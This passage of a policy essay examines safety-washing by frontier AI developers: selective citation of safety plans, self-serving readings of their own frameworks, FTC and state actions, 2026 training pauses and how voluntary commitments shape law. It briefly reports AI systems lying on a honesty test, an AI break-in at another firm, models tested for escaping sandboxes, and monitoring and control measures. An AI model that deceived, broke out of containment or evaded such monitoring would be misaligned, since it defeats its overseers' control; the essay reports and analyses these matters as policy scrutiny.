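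A developer that sincerely overrates a safety plan is still safety-washing unless it discloses that the plan's author disagrees. Suppose its leaders believe the plan brings the risk below 1 per cent, while the author estimates 10 per cent. If the company publishes both figures and explains its reasons, readers can see that people who have studied the problem disagree. If it publishes only its own conclusion next to the author's name, readers will assume that the author agrees, and the company benefits from an endorsement the author never gave, even though nobody has lied.

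An investor who quotes the plan to defend a developer can himself be safety-washing, since he profits if people believe him. In Delmas and Burbano's terms, the developer is merely silent. It takes part in the safety-washing if it supplied the investor's talking points, links to his essay or sends reporters to him when they ask about safety. Otherwise, critics can fairly say that it should have corrected a claim it knew to be false, but this failure of candour is less serious than making the claim.

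### The word as a weapon

A reader of the 2023 post objected to the whole idea of safety-washing. Outsiders can check a company's carbon emissions or its treatment of animals, the reader argued, but they can hardly say objectively that a company is doing AI safety wrong when nobody knows the correct approach. People would end up using the term to attack anybody who disagreed with their favourite approach. The reader gave the example of a researcher who believes that AI could do a great deal of harm but finds the arguments about human extinction flimsy, and therefore works on the dangers of existing systems. This researcher is making AI safer and can honestly say so, but could still be accused of safety-washing.

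The post's writer did not want to give people another term to attack others with, but doubted that people know the right answers about climate or humane farming as well as the reader supposed. The record of greenwashing suggests that the worry is reasonable. TerraChoice found that over 95 per cent of the products it surveyed in 2008 and 2009 had at least one of its "seven sins of greenwashing", which makes the charge too broad to help shoppers choose between products.

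In technology ethics, Bietti argues that the condemnation of ethics washing has led to "ethics bashing", in which critics treat ethics as nothing more than company boards and voluntary codes. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, adds that criticism of AI can let the rest of us avoid responsibility for the values these systems embody. The equivalent in AI safety would be to dismiss every minimal plan as cover, including those that would prevent a disaster if carried out.

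This objection doesn't affect most of the four questions, because people can answer them without agreeing about how to make AI safe. Anyone with enough access can check whether a developer did what the plan asks, and anyone can compare a quotation with the original. The exception is the question about remaining risk. If critics may use their own estimates, a pessimist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent will find safety-washing in every optimistic sentence a developer publishes. It is fairer to compare the developer's claim with its own estimate or that of the plan's author. A critic who thinks both estimates are too low disagrees about risk, and should argue for a higher figure without accusing anyone of safety-washing.

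This restriction seems to reward vagueness. A developer could cite Hobbhahn, who gave no figure, and publish no estimate of its own, leaving nothing to measure its claim against. The answer is to ask for evidence. A company that says a plan makes its models safe enough should be able to show why it believes this. If it cannot, it has claimed more than it can justify, whatever the true risk turns out to be.

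Asking for evidence can go wrong too. A commenter on Scholl's post said that researchers who claim their work reduces extinction risk should fill in a questionnaire explaining how. Another feared that such forms would mostly increase safety-washing, because people would learn to talk about safety whether or not their work was relevant to it. Developers could likewise paste an author's conditions under every citation until hardly anybody reads them, though journalists and employees could still use them.

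### Deceptive claims in American law

American consumer law also requires evidence from companies. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, has long treated a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anybody, but according to Delmas and Burbano, the Act adds criminal liability for violations committed with intent to defraud or mislead.

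Kmart's conduct in a 2009 FTC case closely resembles that of the developer that leaves out a plan's dire circumstances. Kmart sold disposable plates as biodegradable, and they may well have broken down in compost. But the FTC alleged that the claim was false and unsubstantiated, because such plates usually end up in landfills, incinerators or recycling plants, where no waste can break down within a reasonably short time. So the claim was true, if at all, only under conditions that hardly any customer met. Delmas and Burbano thought the case showed how uncertain the law was, because by that standard even a piece of fruit might not count as biodegradable.

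*FTC Blog Updates* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarises two cases from November 2026 that match other parts of the test. The FTC accuses Hims and Hers, a telehealth company, of sharing customers' health information with Meta and others despite assurances that its services protected their privacy. The alleged conduct is like that of a developer that cites a safety plan and does the opposite. The agency also reached a proposed settlement with Stream Auto Outlet, a car dealer that allegedly advertised low prices and disclosed the thousands of dollars of required down payment in small print, on a page behind a pop-up. By the same reasoning, a developer could not rely on an admission that its customers would never find. No court has found in either case that the company broke the law.

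However, the law is a poor fit for much of the dispute about minimal plans. Delmas and Burbano write that federal regulation of greenwashing reaches only the advertising of products and services. A business that buys access to a model because the seller claims to follow a respected safety plan might have a complaint the FTC could take up. A recruit who joins the company for the same reason, or a senator who votes against a bill for that reason, probably would not. Delmas and Burbano also found that enforcement was rare. The FTC brought 37 environmental cases between 1990 and 2000, then none until 2009, when it brought five.

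On 30 September 2026, a senior official confirmed a broad FTC investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation concerns alleged unfair or deceptive acts and possible harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later, the FTC sent each company a demand for information more than fifty pages long. According to Maria Curi's source in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026), the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies.

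By asking about marketing and safeguards together, the FTC could compare what the companies said with what they did. But a series of incidents involving AI agents seems to have prompted the investigation, and the reported demands do not mention independent safety plans. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that the FTC has also included METR, whose assessments both companies have used, in the investigation. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had taken no formal action against either company, and being investigated does not mean that they have been accused of wrongdoing.

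State governments have gone further. On 14 October the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to adequately disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. The suits are mostly about harm to children and other vulnerable users, so they have little to do with AI takeover. But according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*, Arkansas also wants to restrict the development of self-improving models until OpenAI adds further safeguards. If a court granted that, a consumer-protection case would limit scaling in a way that no developer's own framework now does.

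## What developers have cited to justify continued scaling

There is no clear known case of a frontier developer citing an independent minimal safety plan as its reason to keep scaling. The closest example is a forum comment by a senior safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who broadly liked Hobbhahn's plan but did not use it to defend his employer. Developers mostly justify continued scaling by citing the benefits of AI, competition from rivals, and their own safety frameworks.

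A citation could still exist in Anthropic's Risk Reports, Amodei's essays, company letters about state bills or investors' remarks to lawmakers, none of which the finding covers. But the critics quoted earlier have not produced one either.

A developer might also use a minimal plan without citing it, by adopting one of its measures or making the same kind of argument as its author. A sympathetic investor or official could cite a plan on the developer's behalf. Such cases are weaker evidence of reputational cover than a citation by the developer itself, since a developer can arrive at the same measure or argument independently and does not control what its supporters cite.

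### Praise from inside Google DeepMind

Rohin Shah leads work at Google DeepMind on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. He was the reader who told Hobbhahn that his talk of catastrophe was overstated. In that comment, Shah called the plan "reasonably close to what I would imagine" and thought developers might well want to carry out its measures. But he did not think all of them were necessary, since a developer without level-four security might still get a good outcome, even if only by luck.

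Shah therefore endorsed Hobbhahn's list but rejected the warning attached to it. Nothing suggests that Google quoted him in a press release, which would have let it benefit from the plan's reputation while omitting Hobbhahn's view that every item was essential. Shah was writing for specialists who could read the plan themselves, and he did not offer it as a reason for his company to continue scaling. His comment shows that the head of a developer's safety team knew and respected a minimal plan, but not that the company relied on it.

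According to the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shah in December 2025, Shah considers catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. He thinks carrying out safety work inside a company with competing demands is harder than knowing what work to do. Because he already thinks disaster is unlikely, he seems not to need a minimal safety plan to justify continuing.

### Google DeepMind's technical approach

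*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI that performs as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It concentrates on misuse, in which a person directs the system to do harm, and on misalignment. It proposes two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model with the right aims, using AI systems to help people judge its work, a method called amplified oversight. Because this may fail, they also limit what the model can access and monitor what it does, as they would with an employee who might be disloyal.

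The reasoning of Shah and colleagues partly resembles that of a minimal plan. They find it plausible that very powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they favour measures that developers can quickly add to their existing training methods. Hobbhahn and Shlegeris also chose measures that suit a company in a hurry, and both include monitoring. But Shah and colleagues credit computer security for much of their second line of defence, so the resemblance does not show that they borrowed it from Hobbhahn or Shlegeris.

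Shah and colleagues differ from Hobbhahn, who expected AI that does safety research to do most of the remaining work. They allow that AI may take over more safety tasks if progress speeds up, but don't make this their main aim. Shah has disputed the common claim that every company plans to have AI do its "alignment homework". He compared using AI this way to hiring good people, which nobody would call a safety plan.

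The paper offers a deliberately limited defence of continued scaling. It describes its approach as exploratory and technical measures as only half of what is needed. It calls for wider agreement on standards to prevent a race to the bottom, and leaves for later any new risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

*All the labs AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison from the reference site AISafety.info, found that Google DeepMind had recommended roughly level-four security for models that could fully automate AI research, but would not adopt it unless others did. If its safeguards proved inadequate, the company "might" pause development. It also warned that its adoption of its safety framework may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar rules. In the framework's first version, Google had offered to go first and hoped that others would follow. Google thus made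 much the same argument about rivals in 2025 as Anthropic did in 2026, but with far less controversy, perhaps because it had never made as firm a promise.

### Whether Google DeepMind has a plan for superintelligence

Some of the industry's harshest critics wanted developers to publish their plans, even bad ones. In a post Rob Bensinger wrote up for them, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its approach to alignment, although they disagreed with the approach. They challenged DeepMind and Anthropic to publish theirs.

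In an online exchange about the 2025 paper, a participant asked Shah whether he had a plan for a misaligned superintelligence. He answered that it made no sense to "have a plan" in the way the AI safety community uses the phrase. His own approach, not necessarily the company's, was to forecast capabilities and risks some distance ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He thought the defences in the paper could also work for superintelligence, though he expected surprises.

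The participant replied that large projects usually start with a roadmap, and put the odds at ten to one or better that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had one early on. If Google DeepMind had none for superintelligence, the participant wanted it to say so loudly, so that its leaders could change course or use the admission to help slow the race. Shah said that in his experience very large projects don't start that way, and that people advise startups against it. When the participant defined a roadmap as a set of core problems and some plausible solutions to try, Shah said the paper contained one by that definition.

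Another participant asked what Google DeepMind would do if its approach failed. On a quick reading, this person had found no estimate of how likely amplified oversight was to fail and nothing about what should happen then, including whether it would be too late to pause. Without that, the participant argued, outsiders could hardly judge whether to let the company proceed. Shah pointed out that plans elsewhere do not usually discuss their own failure, citing the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The participant answered that everyone knew a nuclear arms race would follow if the Baruch Plan failed, but nobody outside Google DeepMind knew what would follow if its approach failed. Shah conceded that he almost never calls the paper a plan. He thought it would be misleading, but not wrong, to say the company had no plan.

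Shah's method of correcting mistakes as they appear depends on developers noticing them in time. He and his co-authors assume that capabilities will not jump suddenly without a comparable jump in computing power or research effort. He also accepted that a method must at some point transfer from AI systems that cannot take over to systems that can, but he thought this step much smaller than the one from Google's existing models to superintelligence. Even if he is right, a company can keep correcting its course indefinitely without ever deciding when to stop, which is why Hobbhahn wanted leaders to agree in advance on evidence that would make them pause.

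### OpenAI's reasons for continuing

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI gives its reasons for continued scaling without naming any outside plan. It argues that AI already speeds up scientific discovery, helps find treatments for diseases and strengthens defences against cyberattacks, so it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". It also wants several companies to succeed, partly to prevent a concentration of power. In 2023 Campos expected Meta and Mistral to use the fear of concentrated power as their reason to keep up with the leading developers, and by 2026 OpenAI, one of those leaders, was using it too.

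OpenAI combines this argument with proposed limits. Under its proposal, the industry would agree on thresholds for how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each one. The company says it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future to it. But these thresholds do not yet exist, and OpenAI does not name a point at which it would stop unilaterally.

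Its candidate for measuring the thresholds is perplexity, which chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates the probability of each possible next one. If it gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *n* tokens that actually come next, its log-perplexity is

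*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

On OpenAI's main test, where a lower score means better predictions, GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40 per cent, and a model scoring 0.69 would give it about 50 per cent. Pachocki links scores below 0.8 to dramatic new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

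According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more such abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be and concedes that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on limits and not to cross them until they can monitor their models better, for example with a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

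A limit on perplexity alone would be easy to get around because perplexity measures only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from the later stages of training, so such a limit would have missed it. Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other measures for this reason. A developer that cites the proposal as evidence of restraint should therefore say what else it would measure and what limit it accepts.

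In September, after Amodei called for a slower pace, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", according to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. But he added that "pacing" does not mean stopping, and said OpenAI had begun writing safety cases before training runs expected to make a model much more capable.

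A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe, and the term carries some prestige because aviation and nuclear power use it. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* more modestly called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those of aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI was still putting its training safety guidelines into practice, according to the Chinese financial reporter 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Under the guidelines, a colleague looks for flaws in the training team's argument and writes a dissent, which the team must answer. A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the argument, and any one of them can veto the training run.

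At the 2025 Paris summit, OpenAI presented its systems as tools that keep people involved in decisions, an assurance that now looks weaker. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz answered that competition would push companies to remove the people once they contributed nothing, and asked what the plan was. By November 2026, Altman seemed to share the worry. In Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he rejected a gradual handover of control to AI and said it would be very bad if the companies treated the next four years like the last four.

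### Developers who interpret their own rules

The best-documented complaints are about the developers' own frameworks. Many come from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and possible violations. One is about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026 and the first it rated High for cybersecurity.

Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that this rating should have triggered protections against misalignment. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the standard in its framework. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the protections were meant only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, an ability it had no robust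 way to test. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was clear. No independent body could settle the matter before the model went on sale.

OpenAI's reading has some basis. The 2025 version of its framework counted a lack of autonomous ability among the safeguards against misaligned AI, since a model that cannot act alone is less dangerous. But OpenAI can rely on this safeguard only if it can show that the model lacks the ability, and it said it had no robust test. Anthropic had taken the opposite approach to a similar doubt in 2025, when it turned on its ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out the danger.

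Nothing suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex caused harm by acting on its own, but the missing test soon proved important. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described an internal model, trained for long tasks, that had failed in ways the company's existing tests did not catch. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests and stronger monitoring, and then restored limited access.

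Google also faced a question about its framework in February, after it released an updated "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update brought meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance. When the Midas Project asked whether there were new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that further evaluations had confirmed the mode was safe. A week after the launch it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. Google may well have done the tests, but outsiders had only its statements to rely on.

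xAI's case is simpler. In August 2025 the company published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the rule did not cover coding models. It later released another model that scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. Gallagher argues that a coding model that acts on its own carries more risk of losing control, so an exemption for such models makes little sense.

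Her organisation exists to find cases like these, and its published list leaves out the times companies kept their promises. But in their replies, as she reports them, the companies dispute how the rules apply more than what happened. In each case the developer could choose an interpretation of the rules that let it release the model.

### Borrowed names

Anthropic comes closest to citing a named outside text in defence of continued scaling. When Karnofsky defended the company's new policy, he quoted METR's 2023 exception, which permits scaling to continue under a condition. He quoted the condition too, so readers could see what METR had asked for. METR's proposal is not a minimal plan, but its permission to keep scaling is more useful to a developer than a list of precautions.

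Pachocki also cited a rival, linking to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* in support of shared safeguards, Free Press Journal reported. A citation like this helps OpenAI look responsible, but it supports a slower pace and gives readers reason to ask whether the company has slowed down.

Citing an evaluator can carry more authority than citing a rival developer. In its review of Anthropic's August Risk Report, METR agreed that the risk was low but doubted the early-warning threshold. Anthropic could truthfully quote the agreement and leave out the doubt. A fair quotation would include both, and the date, because a judgement about July's models does not cover later ones.

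Two people at METR praised OpenAI when it published its perplexity figures. Ajeya Cotra was very glad the company had done so. Another, posting in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, gave "huge kudos" for OpenAI's recent disclosures but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing. Both were praising openness, so a company would be wrong to quote them as approving of its safety. Yudkowsky and Soares risked being misread in the same way when they supported OpenAI for publishing an approach they disagreed with.

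Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* reports that in September President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, arguing that the United States must keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI, wins". This is the most prominent defence of scaling among officials, and it does not rely on safety plans. It is a blunter version of Anthropic's argument about rivals and leaves out the duty to report on the danger.

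### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI stopped or delayed some of its most valuable work several times in 2026. In August it suspended reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards for good results) for two weeks on models it meant to deploy, while its largest planned run remained on hold. It did this because of the break-in at Hugging Face and preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's highest danger level for cybersecurity, Critical. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the stricter security also caused significant costs and research delays.

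OpenAI also extended its monitoring. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Monitoring, which was also on Hobbhahn's list, takes a noticeable amount of computing power, adding about 20 per cent to that needed to run the models it covers.

Altman called the August pause consistent with OpenAI's commitment to step in when its models begin to outpace its ability to keep them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI had promised in its 2025 framework to pause training on any model with Critical capabilities, and it acted while the evidence was still preliminary. The framework seems to have worked much as intended. OpenAI then released Astra in early September, and outsiders could not easily tell how much had changed in those few weeks.

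Later in September, besides pausing the training of its most capable models, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Astra's successor, on the eve of its developer conference. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse in safety tests. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company considered it responsible to train its frontier models without live internet access, and had teams of its strongest models try to break out of its closed test environments.

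The August pause is weak evidence of good faith, because any company whose AI had just broken into another firm might pause for two weeks to calm people down. OpenAI also abandoned a release just before its own conference and published figures that show competitors where it stands. It is harder to explain why a cynical company would do either, though the abandoned release became public through a newspaper report.

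But OpenAI also kept scaling. According to a footnote to Pachocki's essay, progress on perplexity accelerated steeply in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power. Its published figures for November include GPT-6.2 and an unreleased model that scores better still. On 30 November OpenAI described the September pause in the past tense, without saying when it had ended or on what evidence. The pauses show that the company will give up time and money for safety, but not that it can tell when a longer pause is needed.

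### The four questions applied

The table applies the four-part test for safety-washing to these cases, leaving out the question about conditions where the developer borrowed nobody's authority.

| Case | Reassures? | Overstates? | Omits conditions? | Gains? | Safety-washing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah praises Hobbhahn's plan | Hardly | No | No, he disputes them openly | Hardly | No |
| Google DeepMind publishes its 2025 approach | Yes | No, it states its limits | Does not apply | Yes | No |
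| OpenAI reports on GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Yes, in the introduction | Does not apply | Yes | Yes, though it qualified the claim later in the report |
| Google answers questions about Deep Think | Yes | Unclear | Does not apply | Yes | Not proven |
| xAI exempts its coding model | Yes | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | Yes |
| Altman describes safety cases | Yes | Somewhat | Yes, the limits on their rigour | Yes | Briefly |
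| Karnofsky quotes METR's exception | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| OpenAI describes its 2026 pauses | Yes | Not on present evidence | Does not apply | Yes | No |

How to judge OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex depends on how much credit the company deserves for admitting, on page 29 of its safety report, that its measures might appear to fall short. An outsider used that admission to criticise OpenAI, but many more people read a safety report's introduction than its later pages. The fair correction would have been to say in the introduction that OpenAI had not applied the misalignment safeguards, and why.

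xAI's defenders could say that the company never hid the score, since anyone could compare it with the published limit. That makes the case easier to detect without making it more honest. People who read the rule in August had no reason to think that it excluded the company's next release.

Altman's remark is the mildest of the three positive verdicts. OpenAI corrected the impression within weeks, before any public complaint on record. If OpenAI later cites its safety cases to defend a particular training run, it will matter whether it repeats the correction and publishes the colleague's dissent along with the argument.

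## Whether low voluntary bars weaken law and rivals' commitments

A modest safety standard could do harm even if every developer described it honestly. Lawmakers might take it as a reason not to legislate, and rivals might lower their own standards to match. Defenders of voluntary standards expect lawmakers to build stricter rules on them. Both the harm and the benefit have occurred since 2023, sometimes from the same standard.

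### Floor or ceiling

A voluntary bar becomes a legal minimum when companies try out a practice, such as publishing a safety framework, and lawmakers then write it into law. The companies make this easier by showing that the practice is feasible and giving lawmakers text to copy. Companies that already comply have little reason to fight the law and some reason to support it, because it also binds their rivals.

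A low voluntary bar becomes a ceiling on regulation when officials cite it as a reason not to act, or when they pass a law that requires only what companies already do and stricter proposals lose support. In the United States, a weak federal law can also override stronger state laws, which is called preemption.

An executive order that President Trump issued in June 2026 invites developers to submit unreleased models for government assessment up to 30 days before they release them to trusted partners, and it rules out compulsory licences. In *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu asks whether the order is a first step toward a statute or whether the administration means it to be permanent. She fears that treating such measures as permanent would produce "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

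The strongest evidence that voluntary commitments act as a ceiling on regulation would be an official who dropped a law he had favoured because companies made a promise. An official who always opposed regulation and now cites the promise is much weaker evidence, since he would probably have found another reason to oppose it. The strongest evidence that commitments act as a floor would be a law that copied the companies' practice and added something they had resisted.

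A voluntary standard can make a strong law less likely while making some law more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a legislature with no standard to copy has a 20 per cent chance of passing a strong law, a 20 per cent chance of passing a weak one, and a 60 per cent chance of passing nothing. With a standard to copy, the chances become 10, 60 and 30 per cent. The standard halves the chance of a strong law, but it still does good on balance if a weak law achieves more than a quarter of what a strong one would. Campos and Hubinger, who disagreed in 2023 about how scaling policies would affect regulation, could therefore each have been partly right.

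### From company frameworks to statutes

Four measures have drawn on the idea of a safety framework, and they differ in how much they add to it.

| Measure | What it shares with company frameworks | What it adds | How developers responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Written safety plans and tests for catastrophic harm | A way to shut a model down completely, yearly outside audits, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic came to favour it on balance |
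| California's SB 53 (2025) | A published framework | Incident reports to the state, protection for whistleblowers, and fines of up to $1 million | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked the state to accept other commitments instead |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025) | A published framework | Faster incident reports and a state office to oversee developers | OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version and asked for a federal law |
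| The EU's code of practice (2025) | A framework and a report on each model | Outside evaluators in many cases, and oversight by the European Commission | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral signed; xAI signed only the safety chapter; Meta refused |

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 1047, used the companies' promises as an argument for his bill. When OpenAI opposed it in August 2024, he replied that it only asked large developers to test their models for catastrophic risks, as they had already committed to do. That understated the bill, since no company had promised to let a state sue it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules. Anthropic first asked for changes, including less power for the state to act before harm occurred, and then wrote that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

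Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that the companies' promises were enough, so the veto is poor evidence that voluntary standards block laws.

In September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which is much closer to what the companies were already doing. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. Anthropic endorsed the bill partly because it and several rivals already did most of this. It warned that without a legal duty, companies might cut back their disclosures to compete.

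In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This is the clearest known case of a developer offering commitments it had made elsewhere in place of a new law. California accepted only a narrow version, under which the state may let companies report incidents under equivalent federal rules.

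SB 53 lets each developer choose its own danger thresholds and safeguards, so it makes a voluntary bar binding without raising it. But it changes the consequences of falling short, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about a developer's compliance with its own framework, whether they mislead customers, recruits or legislators. The dispute over whether OpenAI had followed its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex arose a month after the law took effect, so a court could in principle settle that kind of dispute.

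A developer can break the law by missing an ambitious target that it never had to set, which also gives companies a reason to promise less. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic now publishes a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties, which keeps its more ambitious document out of the regulator's reach. They add that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that California and the European Union expect companies to give officials. Anthropic offers these reports to partly make up for its lost pause commitment, but it would have to give governments much of that information anyway, so what the reports add is public access to it.

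New York offers the best evidence that low voluntary standards can limit how strict the law becomes. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's SB 53. She presented the result as a common benchmark for the two states. California had based its law on what companies already did, and New York then gave up a stricter rule to match California. The final act still improves on SB 53 in places, and New York might have passed nothing without an existing law to follow, but the companies' practice set the approximate level for both states.

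The European code has the strictest requirements. Its signatories must sort risks into tiers, justify the level they accept and, in many cases, bring in outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are binding. Meta refused to sign because it thought the code went far beyond the Act, but it must still show the Commission that it complies in some other way, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In Europe, companies' frameworks became a real minimum standard. The outcome seems to have differed from California's because the European Union passed a general law before it wrote the details, so developers were negotiating over how to comply and could no longer offer a promise in place of the law.

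### Clauses about competitors

Rival developers can weaken their own commitments after one company does, even without any action by lawmakers. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic's 2026 revision would encourage this, but the revision's most permissive idea had already spread. By the spring of 2025, three of Anthropic's largest competitors had something comparable to its old escape clause.

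Google DeepMind's version is the loosest, a general warning that its adoption may depend on others. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

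Meta's 2025 framework has a similar effect because it reserves its highest danger level for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival's model already makes the attack possible, Meta's model falls outside that level, so the strict requirement never applies and Meta doesn't need to lower any safeguard.

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding of these, especially the duty to announce the change. But a promise to stay more protective than a rival requires little if the rival is very careless. As with marginal risk, a group of developers who all followed this rule could end up only slightly more careful than the least careful among them, with each having judged correctly that its own step added little to the total risk.

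There is some evidence, but not much, that companies weakened their frameworks after February 2026. AI Safety Index reviewers complained about weakened pause promises, which shows a general retreat but not its cause, and much of the relevant language at Google and OpenAI dates from 2025. No rival is known to have cited Anthropic's revision as its reason, but this is only weak evidence against copying, since a company that copies a competitor's retreat has no motive to say so.

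OpenAI's conduct is better evidence against simple imitation. By August it had a clause of its own, and a competitor had openly dropped its pause commitment, but OpenAI suspended training anyway. Companies can also copy stronger commitments. Anthropic's revised policy commits it to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for others to agree, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Companies seem more willing to copy openness than limits on what they may build.

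### The White House accord as a test

The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 is a harder test than the state laws because the government adopted a low bar while stricter bills were pending in Congress.

The accord's controls cover hacking and biological and chemical threats, and companies must try to stop their models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards. The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company may choose its own. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. Ignacio Cofone had described the general pattern three months earlier in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*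 (2026), arguing that AI providers increasingly set the standards used to measure their systems.

The accord lists no penalties. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that Trump called it "morally binding", and that Richard Blumenthal replied at a Senate hearing the next day that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. The accord may still have some legal force. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise, and that courts might come to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care. A company that had never signed could then lose a negligence case for falling short of it. But the Cato analysis also raises the question of who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust".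 It is hard to prove that a company has broken such a vague promise, and a court could rule on negligence only after an accident.

#### Who thought it was enough

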